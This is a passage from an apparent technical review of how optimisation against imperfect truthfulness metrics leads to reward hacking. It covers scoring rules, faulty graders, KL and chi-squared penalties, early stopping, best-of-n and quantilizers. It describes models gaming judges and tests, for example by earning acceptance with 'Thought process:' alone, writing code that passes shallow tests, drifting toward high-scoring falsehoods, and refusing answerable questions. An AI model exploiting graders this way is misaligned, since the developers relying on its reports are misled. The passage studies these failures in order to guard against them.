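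| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that a hackable reward may do no harm on many datasets, but their model might have been giving up on questions with missing paragraphs, which the HotpotQA test in this comparison would not have shown. That test kept both paragraphs needed for each answer, so the model had a good chance of being right. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained and tested on unmodified HotpotQA also lost only about a point of accuracy under the logarithmic penalty, while one trained and tested on the modified version lost most of its accuracy.

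The results for RLCR are the best practical evidence that a proper scoring rule can withstand optimisation. Training had no KL penalty, and the rewards for correctness and calibration both rose throughout. Accuracy was within a point of that of the model trained for correctness alone. However, training lasted only one pass through 20,000 questions, and Damani and colleagues did not test whether results would start to worsen under much heavier optimisation pressure.

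On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved the starting model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question in separate attempts, its stated probabilities for them often added up to more than 100%. Training for correctness alone made calibration on these tasks worse, because the model almost always stated a confidence of 85% to 100%. On one set of commonsense questions, this high confidence looked like good calibration because accuracy was about 90%.

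### Answers that contain several claims

The theory assumes one answer per question, graded as right or wrong. A biography contains many claims, and the model chooses which ones to include. If a developer applies the RLCR reward to each claim and sums the rewards, a claim with probability p of being true adds p² to the expected total. Even a claim with a 10% chance of being true adds 0.01, so the model can always raise the expected total by adding more such claims. If the developer averages the rewards instead, the model does best by making only the claim most likely to be true.

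With the Brier score alone, each uncertain claim lowers the total by p(1 − p), and an answer without claims earns the maximum. All three versions reward honest probabilities, but none rewards choosing the claims a reader needs. The developer still has to add a measure of relevance or completeness, which has the same weaknesses as claim checkers.

### Calibration to a faulty grader

Because a scoring rule relies on a grader to decide which answers were right, the best report is really the probability that the grader will accept the answer. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. An answer with probability p of being true then has an acceptance probability of

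m = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p.

For p = 0.3, the optimal report is 0.425. More training would bring the model's report closer to this wrong figure. With this grader, a model is overconfident about answers with less than an 80% chance of being true and underconfident about those with more than 80%. It would state 20% for an answer it knew to be false and 95% for one it knew to be true.

A developer who measured calibration with the same grader would find it perfect, since the grader accepts 42.5% of the answers given with 42.5% confidence. If the error rates are known and constant, the developer can recover the true probability as (q − 0.20)/0.75. Real error rates, like those in reference labels, vary with the subject and the kind of mistake, so a single correction will rarely suit every answer.

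The graders used in these experiments can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept an answer if its word overlap with a reference answer is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rule would accept "George H. W. Bush", with an overlap of 0.86, when the right answer is "George W. Bush". Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match, which rejects a right answer in different words. If it rejects a fifth of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is certain and right should state 80% confidence to maximise its expected reward. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable.

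The problem is worse when the policy can choose answers that the grader misjudges. Under the RLCR reward, the best expected reward for an answer is m², which rises with m, so the reward favours the same answer as a plain reward for acceptance. In the earlier example, the judge accepts the words "Thought process:" 67% of the time. A model that wrote only these words and stated 67% confidence would earn 0.45 on average, while a genuine attempt with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.17.

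A proper scoring rule keeps the developer from adding another flaw to the metric through the confidence reward, and it makes the stated probabilities useful where the grader is reliable. It does not protect the metric against the grader's false positives.

### Forecasts that change their outcome

The proof also assumes that the stated probability does not affect whether the answer is right. This holds for most questions about the past, but public forecasts can change what people do. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*.

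Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and customers withdraw more money when the forecast is worse. If the model states the probability q, the bank fails with probability P = 0.2 + 0.6q. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because only then does the bank's chance of failing equal the forecast. The expected Brier score is

−(q − P)² − P(1 − P).

The second term would be fixed if the forecast had no influence on the outcome, but here it depends on q, so the model can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

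| Forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | −0.20 |

Both extreme forecasts score better than the accurate one, although each is wrong by 20 percentage points. Enough optimisation pressure would push the model towards one of them, and the scoring rule would not favour the one that saves the bank. The effect is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If the chance of failure were 0.3 + 0.3q, the accurate forecast would be about 43%, but the best-scoring one would be 37.5%, which would make the actual chance about 41%.

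The same thing can happen during training if a judge sees the stated confidence. A judge that is more likely to accept a confident answer rewards the model for overstating its confidence. Developers can prevent this by showing the judge only the final answer from the model's output. Damani and colleagues did this in their evaluations, where the judge saw the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, but none of its reasoning.

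### Reward normalisation

Even with a proper scoring rule and a perfect grader, the training algorithm can change what the model learns. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, samples a group of outputs for each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. In its usual form, it also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) report in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO causes overconfidence when outcomes are uncertain.

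A simple case shows how the division can have this effect. Suppose a model forecasts events that happen 70% of the time, and all the outputs in a group concern the same event. Their reports vary slightly around q. If the event happens, higher reports earn more, and under the Brier score the advantage of a slightly higher report is proportional to 1 − q. If it does not happen, lower reports earn more, in proportion to q. Without the division, the upward and downward pressures balance when

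0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q,

which gives q = 0.7, the correct report.

The division rescales every group to the same spread, which removes the factors 1 − q and q. The report is then pushed up 70% of the time and down by the same amount 30% of the time, so it rises towards 100%. Likewise, reports on events with a chance below 50% fall towards zero. The scoring rule is still proper, but the model is no longer maximising its expected score.

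The effect is less clear-cut when a group contains both right and wrong answers, as often happens in mathematics. It should be strongest where the model gives the same uncertain answer every time, which is likely for obscure facts. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, so their results do not show how well the same rewards would work with that division.

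## KL penalties as a limit on pressure

Proper scoring rules and better judges still leave some errors in a metric, so developers also limit how far training can move the policy. They usually do this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues explain that this should keep the policy's answers close to the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors are small enough to do little harm.

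### The objective and its solution

If U(y) is the proxy score of answer y, training with a KL penalty maximises

E_π[U(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β is the price of one nat of KL in units of score. The best policy under this objective is the starting policy with every answer reweighted by its score:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

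*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives U(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and e^(U/β) as the weight of the evidence for each answer.

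In the earlier example of a false answer with the top score, the starting policy gives that answer once in 10,000 draws and a true answer 20% of the time. Suppose the metric gives that false answer a score of 1, true answers 0.8 and all other false answers 0.3.

| β | KL (nats) | True answers | False top scorer | Other false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 29% | 0.02% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.1% | 25% |
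| 0.07 | 1.6 | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 72% | 28% | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 8% | 92% | under 0.01% |

As with best-of-n, accuracy first rises and then collapses as β decreases. The useful range of β is narrow, since the share of true answers falls from 97% at β = 0.05 to 8% at β = 0.02.

When the grader gives only 0 or 1, however, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor, so the mix of accepted answers never changes. If 5% of the accepted answers are false at the start, 5% are false at any β. Without a penalty, every mix of accepted answers earns the same reward, so nothing in the objective counteracts a drift towards the false ones. Even a small penalty therefore has some value with this kind of grader, although real training learns from limited samples and may end up far from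 the ideal solution.

### A price and a ceiling

With a KL penalty, moving the policy further improves the penalised objective as long as another nat raises the average score by more than β, so the final KL depends on the scores. If the developer in the example changed the metric's scale from 0–1 to 0–10 and left β at 0.2, this would have the same effect as lowering β to 0.02 on the old scale, and the share of true answers would fall from 75% to 8%.

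Under a ceiling, training maximises the score while keeping the KL at or below K nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that the solution has the same form, with whatever β makes the KL equal to K. Rescaling the score then has no effect. In the example, a ceiling of 2 nats would leave about 91% of the answers true on either scale.

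Mroueh defines the ceiling as an average over questions, as do Aouad and colleagues. An average KL of 2 nats can mean 40 nats on one question in twenty and no change on the others, so a developer who worries about particular subjects needs to measure KL on them separately.

### How far the average error can move

Let X be the metric's error on an answer, meaning its score minus the answer's true value. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the starting policy if

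ln E₀[e^(t(X − E₀[X]))] ≤ t²s²/2 for every t.

A normal error with standard deviation s meets this condition exactly. The inequality that gave the limit σ√(2K) on the gain in quality then applies to the error too, with s in place of σ. Within a ceiling of K nats,

rise in average error ≤ s√(2K).

Mroueh proves the same bound for the average reward, in both directions. With s = 0.1 and K = 2, the average error can shift by at most 0.2. A developer can use this to check for real improvement, because the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus s√(2K). If the average proxy score has risen by 0.3, the answers have improved by at least 0.1, but if it has risen by only 0.15, they may have become worse.

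s is hard to estimate, and it can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error when large errors are rare. Suppose a metric is exact except that it gives full marks to one kind of worthless false answer, which the starting policy produces once in 10,000 draws. The standard deviation of the error is 0.01, and using that as s would suggest a shift of at most 0.02 at 2 nats. But the smallest s that satisfies the condition is about 0.23, and a policy within 2 nats can give the false answer 28% of the time. A developer who estimated s from 1,000 hand-checked answers would probably see no errors.

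### The cost of making a rare answer common

The 28% comes from a more exact calculation for a single kind of answer. To raise its probability from e to q, a policy needs a KL of at least

q·ln(q/e) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − e)).

This is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one with probability e. Sorting answers into two groups cannot increase the KL divergence, so the KL between the full policies is at least this large. It equals this value if the proportions within each group stay the same.

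| Starting rate | KL to reach 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| 1% | – | 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 20% | – | – | 0.22 | 1.1 |

A KL limit of 2 nats prevents a false answer with an initial probability of one in 10,000 from becoming the usual one, since raising its probability to one half takes about 3.9 nats. But the limit does little to prevent smaller increases. Raising the probability to 1% takes only about 0.04 nats, and in a system that answers a million questions a day, this would mean 10,000 such answers a day instead of 100.

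The last row is probably more relevant to popular misconceptions. If the starting policy already repeats a misconception 20% of the time and the metric accepts it, raising that rate to 50% requires a KL divergence of 0.22 nats. A ceiling low enough to prevent this would also prevent useful training. The ceiling also limits how much training can correct errors. If the starting policy gives the right answer to an obscure question once in 10,000 draws, no policy within 2 nats of it can be right more than 28% of the time, however good the metric is.

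### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound on the average error fails when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. They construct this policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of a score above t. In a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

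The following figures use the heavy-tailed error from the earlier comparison, which exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³, and set c to 1.

| Threshold t | New probability of a larger error | Increase in average error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.0017 |

With a normal error of standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting policy 99.99% of the time and gets all of its gain in score from one answer in 10,000. Its KL would look reassuringly small even though its answers are no truer on average.

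The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the KL will more likely both keep growing, and then truth may improve too. They are more pessimistic about a ceiling on the KL, or a β that a program adjusts to hold the KL at a target. Their argument uses a toy model in which a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives an answer with an extreme error, and how extreme that error is. Once the average score is large, reducing quality reduces the KL while barely lowering the score, so they expect, but do not prove, that quality will end up near its starting level.

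A maximum score rules out the extreme form of the problem. If no error can exceed 1, an answer that appears 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.001 to the average error. Most truthfulness metrics have such a maximum, but a reward that adds a point for each supported claim is capped only by the limit on length. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the truth, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite, that loosening the penalty raises average truth without limit, provided truth itself has no upper bound.

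KL penalties work well against strings that the starting policy would almost never write. For example, Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that get high reward from the Starling reward model. A policy that used the best string they found for 1% of its answers would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward.

### Changes of style and changes of fact

A truthfulness metric should limit changes in what answers assert, but the KL of whole answers also counts changes in how they are worded. It is the sum of two parts:

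KL of whole answers = KL of the assertions + average KL of the wording, given the assertions.

Suppose a reference model gives one date for a battle 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A policy that always gives the first date adds ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, to the KL divergence through its choice of date. A slight change of tone that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 10 nats over a 200-token answer.

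A ceiling on the total still limits changes of fact, because neither part can be negative. But a ceiling of 2 nats would forbid the harmless change of tone and allow the model to settle on the wrong date in three such cases in one answer. A measured total of 10 nats could likewise come almost entirely from tone or almost entirely from new claims. For short factual questions, a developer can estimate the factual part alone by sampling both policies many times and comparing how often they give each answer.

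### The effect of a penalty on the gold score

Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve its gold score. The gold score levelled off earlier in training, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

This is less surprising given that the objective rewards the most proxy score per nat. If the extra score comes from the proxy's errors, the answers do not improve. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

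Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which itself discourages each update from moving the policy far from its recent version. This indirectly slows the policy's departure from the starting policy. It seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they did not know why.

### Chi-squared divergence

Two later papers argue that the trouble lies with KL itself and propose chi-squared divergence in its place or alongside it:

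χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Large increases in probability therefore cost far more.

| Change | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| True answers rise from 20% to 60% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| A false answer rises from one in 10,000 to 1% | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| A false answer rises from one in 10,000 to 50% | 3.9 | 2,499 |

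The KL penalty for making the rare falsehood a hundred times more common is a tenth of the penalty for tripling the share of true answers. The chi-squared penalty is almost the same for both changes.

*Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from this divergence that needs only the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. Measure both in standard deviations. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √χ². It follows that

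true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40, while a proxy gain below 0.44 does not guarantee any true gain. This bound and the KL bound both hold when errors depend on the truth, but only this one holds with heavy tails, as long as the variance is finite. The bound also suggests how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the coefficient as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weakly correlated proxy needs a stronger penalty.

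The advantage is much smaller in practice than in theory. In a test with a chatbot, *Correlated Proxies* used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median of five runs at each penalty's best coefficient.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
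| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties' results is less than the spread of the KL runs, though chi-squared gave steadier results. Choosing the best coefficient also required the true reward, which a developer would not have. Even the "true" reward model was imperfect, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

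These results are compatible with Gao's. An unpenalised run that continues too long can end up far below its starting point. A penalty prevents this, but stopping the run at the right moment might have worked equally well.

A KL penalty can apply to the model's actions or to the situations they lead to. The choice makes no difference for single answers, but it can matter a great deal for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, *Correlated Proxies* found that small changes in each dose took patients far outside the healthy range of glucose. Penalising changes in the resulting situations improved on the starting policy, but penalising changes in each action did not. A model that searches the web repeatedly before answering might have the same problem, because a slightly different query can lead it to quite different sources.

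*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the KL and chi-squared divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this combined penalty can make an answer at most about 1 + R/β times as probable as it was under the reference policy π₀, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,026. The method changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀), and also clips extreme values. The paper proves that the amount of data the method needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For methods that use KL alone, the amount depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose.

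They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The starting policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time and a worthless one nearly half of the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, and a false one, worth 0, so rarely that the preference data may include neither. A reward model that fits the data perfectly might then give the false answer the same score as the excellent one.

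If each rare answer starts at 0.05% and β is 0.05, the KL solution gives the false answer 96% of the time. The combined penalty gives the false answer 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%. Raising β to 0.15 narrows the gap, with the KL solution then giving the safe answer 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate example that no β lets direct preference optimisation match their method as the data grow.

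The chi-squared penalty does not distinguish true answers from false ones either. When the starting policy rarely gives the right answer, a stricter penalty on large increases in probability makes the error harder to correct.

### KL terms in recent training runs

Training runs from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they use a KL penalty and how they set it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) fixed a target KL of 0.15 and let a controller adjust β throughout training, because the same β produced different amounts of KL in models of different sizes. This had made it hard to compare models ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They describe the target as comparable to the final KL of 0.075 that Ettinger and colleagues reported in 2025. In preference learning with a lie detector, a more accurate detector and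 tighter control of KL both favour honesty.

Such figures are hard to compare with a KL budget for whole answers. If the 0.15 is an average per token, the total for a 100-token answer could be 15 nats. The KL is also measured from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so it leaves out the changes from that fine-tuning.

Damani and colleagues trained their models without a KL penalty, while Yue and Vance used one, which was the same in every run. Despite this penalty, training with a strict judge led one model to refuse questions about former capitals that it had previously got right. This may be because the model already said "I don't know" fairly often before training, so saying it more often would have added little KL.

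## Early stopping and limited selection

The KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments worked much like early stopping, so a developer might simply stop training early. A developer who selects among answers instead of training can draw fewer of them. Both limits are easy to apply, but someone has to choose the stopping point or the number of draws. A poor choice either allows overoptimisation or gives up much of the improvement the metric could provide.

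### Why a training run turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turn geometrically. The simplest case is a single question with three possible answers. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, so the possible policies fill a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

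Suppose the metric scores a true answer 0.8, a polished false answer 1 and a clumsy false answer 0, and the starting policy produces all three equally often.

| Stage | True answer | Polished false answer | Clumsy false answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
| Edge of the triangle | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.91 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the score is to move probability from the clumsy answer to both of the others, which also raises accuracy. Once the clumsy answer has no probability left, the policy is on an edge of the triangle, and the score can rise further only if probability moves from the true answer to the polished false one, which lowers accuracy.

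For tasks with several steps, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and a run can meet many of its edges and faces. Each one deflects the run further from the proxy's original direction, so a decline becomes more likely as pressure increases.

They measure how far the proxy differs from the truth by the angle between two vectors. For a single question, these are the list of scores and the list of truth values, each with its average subtracted. The cosine of the angle equals the correlation between score and truth across all possible answers. In the example the cosine is 0.33, so the angle is about 71°. The angle is zero only if the proxy and the truth rank all policies in the same order. If it is below 90° and the policy starts away from any edge,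 following the proxy helps at first.

### A rule for stopping in time

Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction could then be at an angle as large as φ + θ to the true reward's direction. The true reward falls if that angle is more than 90°, so it cannot fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently, as long as cos φ is at least sin θ.

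The developer can calculate cos φ without knowing the truth, because it is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by the largest gain per unit of distance that any direction offers. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance).

Along a path of steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once one step fails the test, all later steps would fail too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, of all the policies on the path, the stopping rule selects the one with the best worst-case true reward.

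In the example, the score rises by 0.75 per unit of distance before the edge and by 0.14 after it, which is 19% as fast. Since sin 11° is 0.19, a developer who set θ to 11° or more would stop at the edge, where accuracy peaks at 44%.

But suppose the true answer had scored 1 and the polished false one 0.8. The angle would be 49°, and the rule would again stop the run at the edge, this time at 56% accuracy, although continuing would have raised accuracy to 100%. The scores and distances are the same in both cases, so the rule cannot distinguish the metric that required early stopping from the one that didn't.

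Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 situations. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another randomly chosen reward in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they mixed the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a truthfulness metric would fail.

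The rule prevented every decline, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. In about four out of five experiments, the true reward did not decline even without the rule, so stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference.

The rule is hard to use on a language model mainly because nobody knows θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the proxy's training data, or directly from expert judgements. But a developer who hand-checks ordinary answers learns only how score and truth correlate among answers the model usually gives, whereas θ gives equal weight to every possible answer, including the strings that a judge wrongly accepts and the starting policy almost never writes.

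If the real angle is larger than the assumed one, the rule may not reduce overoptimisation at all. A developer who assumed 10° in the first example would have let accuracy fall to zero. But assuming a large angle to be safe gives up possible improvement, because at θ = 60° the run has to stop once the gain per unit of distance drops below 87% of its maximum.

The rule also requires the distance between successive policies. For written answers, this means comparing the probabilities of every possible text. Sampling can approximate the distance, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. They also suggest using the rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, instead of when to end the run. This might suit language models better, but it still requires θ.

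### Choosing n with gold labels

Limits on best-of-n are easier to study, because a developer can calculate the effect of every n from one batch of answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a procedure called HedgeTune for doing this. The developer ranks the answers by proxy score and adds gold labels. If r(u) is the average truth of answers at rank u, the average truth under best-of-n is

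A(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

and it changes with n at the rate

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

HedgeTune searches for the n at which this rate is zero. Suppose the chance that an answer is true equals its rank, except that all answers in the top 2% are false. Then A(n) = 0.98ⁿ⁺¹·n/(n + 1). Accuracy is 48% at n = 1, peaks at 74% at n = 7, then falls to 67% at n = 16 and 35% at n = 50.

Soft best-of-n is a gentler form of selection. It draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every draw is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The developer can adjust the strength of selection by tuning λ while keeping n fixed.

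In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a proxy that matched the true reward except in the top 5%, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ improved the expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. Both methods were compared at the same n, so the result does not show that softening beats choosing a smaller n.

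A more realistic test used small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences. The tuned methods reached the peak and avoided the decline beyond it. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold measure from the start, the best λ was zero, so a developer can also use gold labels to find out that a metric should not be optimised against at all. The gold measure was again preference rather than truth.

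The researchers also propose sampling a random number of answers, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. When scores are spread evenly, the KL divergence of this method is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed for the same average score. A developer could use it to imitate training with KL penalties of different strengths without doing any training.

The paper claims that average truth under best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows, which is too strong. Suppose only answers ranked between 0.3 and 0.6 or above 0.95 are true. Accuracy is then 35% at n = 1, 37% at n = 2, 30% at n = 5 and 41% at n = 10, after which it approaches 100%. A search for a single turning point might return n = 2, or even the worst value, n = 5. The claim holds if truth rises with rank up to some point and falls after it.

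Rare errors are a bigger problem in practice. A sample of 1,000 labelled answers would probably not include the false top-scoring answer from the earlier example, and without it HedgeTune would not limit n.

### Resampling until a test accepts the answer

With a pass-or-fail metric, a developer can keep sampling until an answer passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this approach for writing computer programs. Their metric was the short set of tests that comes with each problem in two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used a much longer set of hidden tests to check whether a program was correct.

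One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted every number to a whole number. It passed the short tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the hidden ones.

More sampling cannot remove such errors. Suppose an attempt is right with probability r, and the tests accept every right program and a share f of wrong ones. Among accepted programs, the share that is right is

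r / (r + f(1 − r)),

however many attempts the developer allows. Weaker models produced more false positives, so in many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts remained less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, which was then a leading model. This is some evidence against the worry that a metric becomes less safe as the policy improves, although nobody had trained these models against the tests.

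Stroebl and colleagues also give a simplified model with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy problems make up 58% of the set, and the rest are hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. The table is calculated from these figures, counting a correct program as 1 and returning no program as 0.

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong but accepted | No program | Value if a wrong program costs 1 | Value if it costs 4 |
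|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

The share of correct programs never falls with more attempts. But most easy problems have an accepted program within one or two attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model.

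On HumanEval, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared when a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the false-positive rate rose more slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when false positives did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

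Accuracy levels off here because a pass-or-fail metric limits the optimisation pressure, however many attempts are allowed. Keeping only accepted answers gives a KL of ln(1/a), where a is the share of answers that the metric accepts. On the hard problems in the table, a is 35%, so the KL never exceeds 1.06 nats. A metric with graded scores has no such ceiling, since best-of-n keeps selecting among answers that a pass-or-fail test would score the same. In Arcadia Alignment's later experiment, which used a judge's scores, selection lowered the accuracy of programs.

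### A bound that does not depend on the metric

*New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a method that limits how much more common any answer can become. A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's answers by score and returns one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top sixteenth when q = 1/16.

Let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer returns answer y. Answers outside the top fraction get probability zero. Those inside keep their relative frequencies, and their probabilities grow by a factor of 1/q so that they add up to 1. Hence

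Q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q.

If c(y) is the harm that answer y does, and is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π₀(y)·c(y) = E₀[c]/q.

So q = 1/16 multiplies the expected harm from any kind of error by at most 16. The proof assumes nothing about the metric, so this bound holds even if the metric gives its highest score to the worst falsehood. It also holds for heavy-tailed errors, which a KL limit fails to control. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy with a KL of 0.0017 nats made some answers about a hundred million times more common, which a sixteenfold cap rules out.

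Best-of-16 and soft best-of-16 have the same cap because each can return only one of its 16 draws, but they differ in how much score they obtain under it. A random pick from the top sixteenth has an average rank of 0.969, compared with 0.941 for best-of-16. A quantilizer could match best-of-16's average rank with a cap of 8.5. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

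Measured by KL, however, best-of-16 applies less pressure than the quantilizer with q = 1/16, at 1.84 nats compared with ln 16, or 2.77. A developer who uses KL as the pressure budget would therefore prefer best-of-n, while one who worries about rare, serious errors would prefer the quantilizer. The quantilizer also takes more computing. One implementation draws 160 answers and picks one of the top ten at random, which has the same sixteenfold cap as best-of-16 but requires ten times as many draws.

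The bound is useful only if the starting policy rarely makes the error. If an invented source appears in 0.01% of the starting policy's answers, it can appear in at most 0.16% of the quantilizer's answers. If the starting policy repeats a misconception in 20% of its answers, the bound is 320%, so it doesn't limit how often the quantilizer repeats it.

The cap also has to apply to the answer as a whole. If a developer picks the better of two versions for each of ten paragraphs in turn, the caps multiply, and some complete answers could become up to 1,024 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm.

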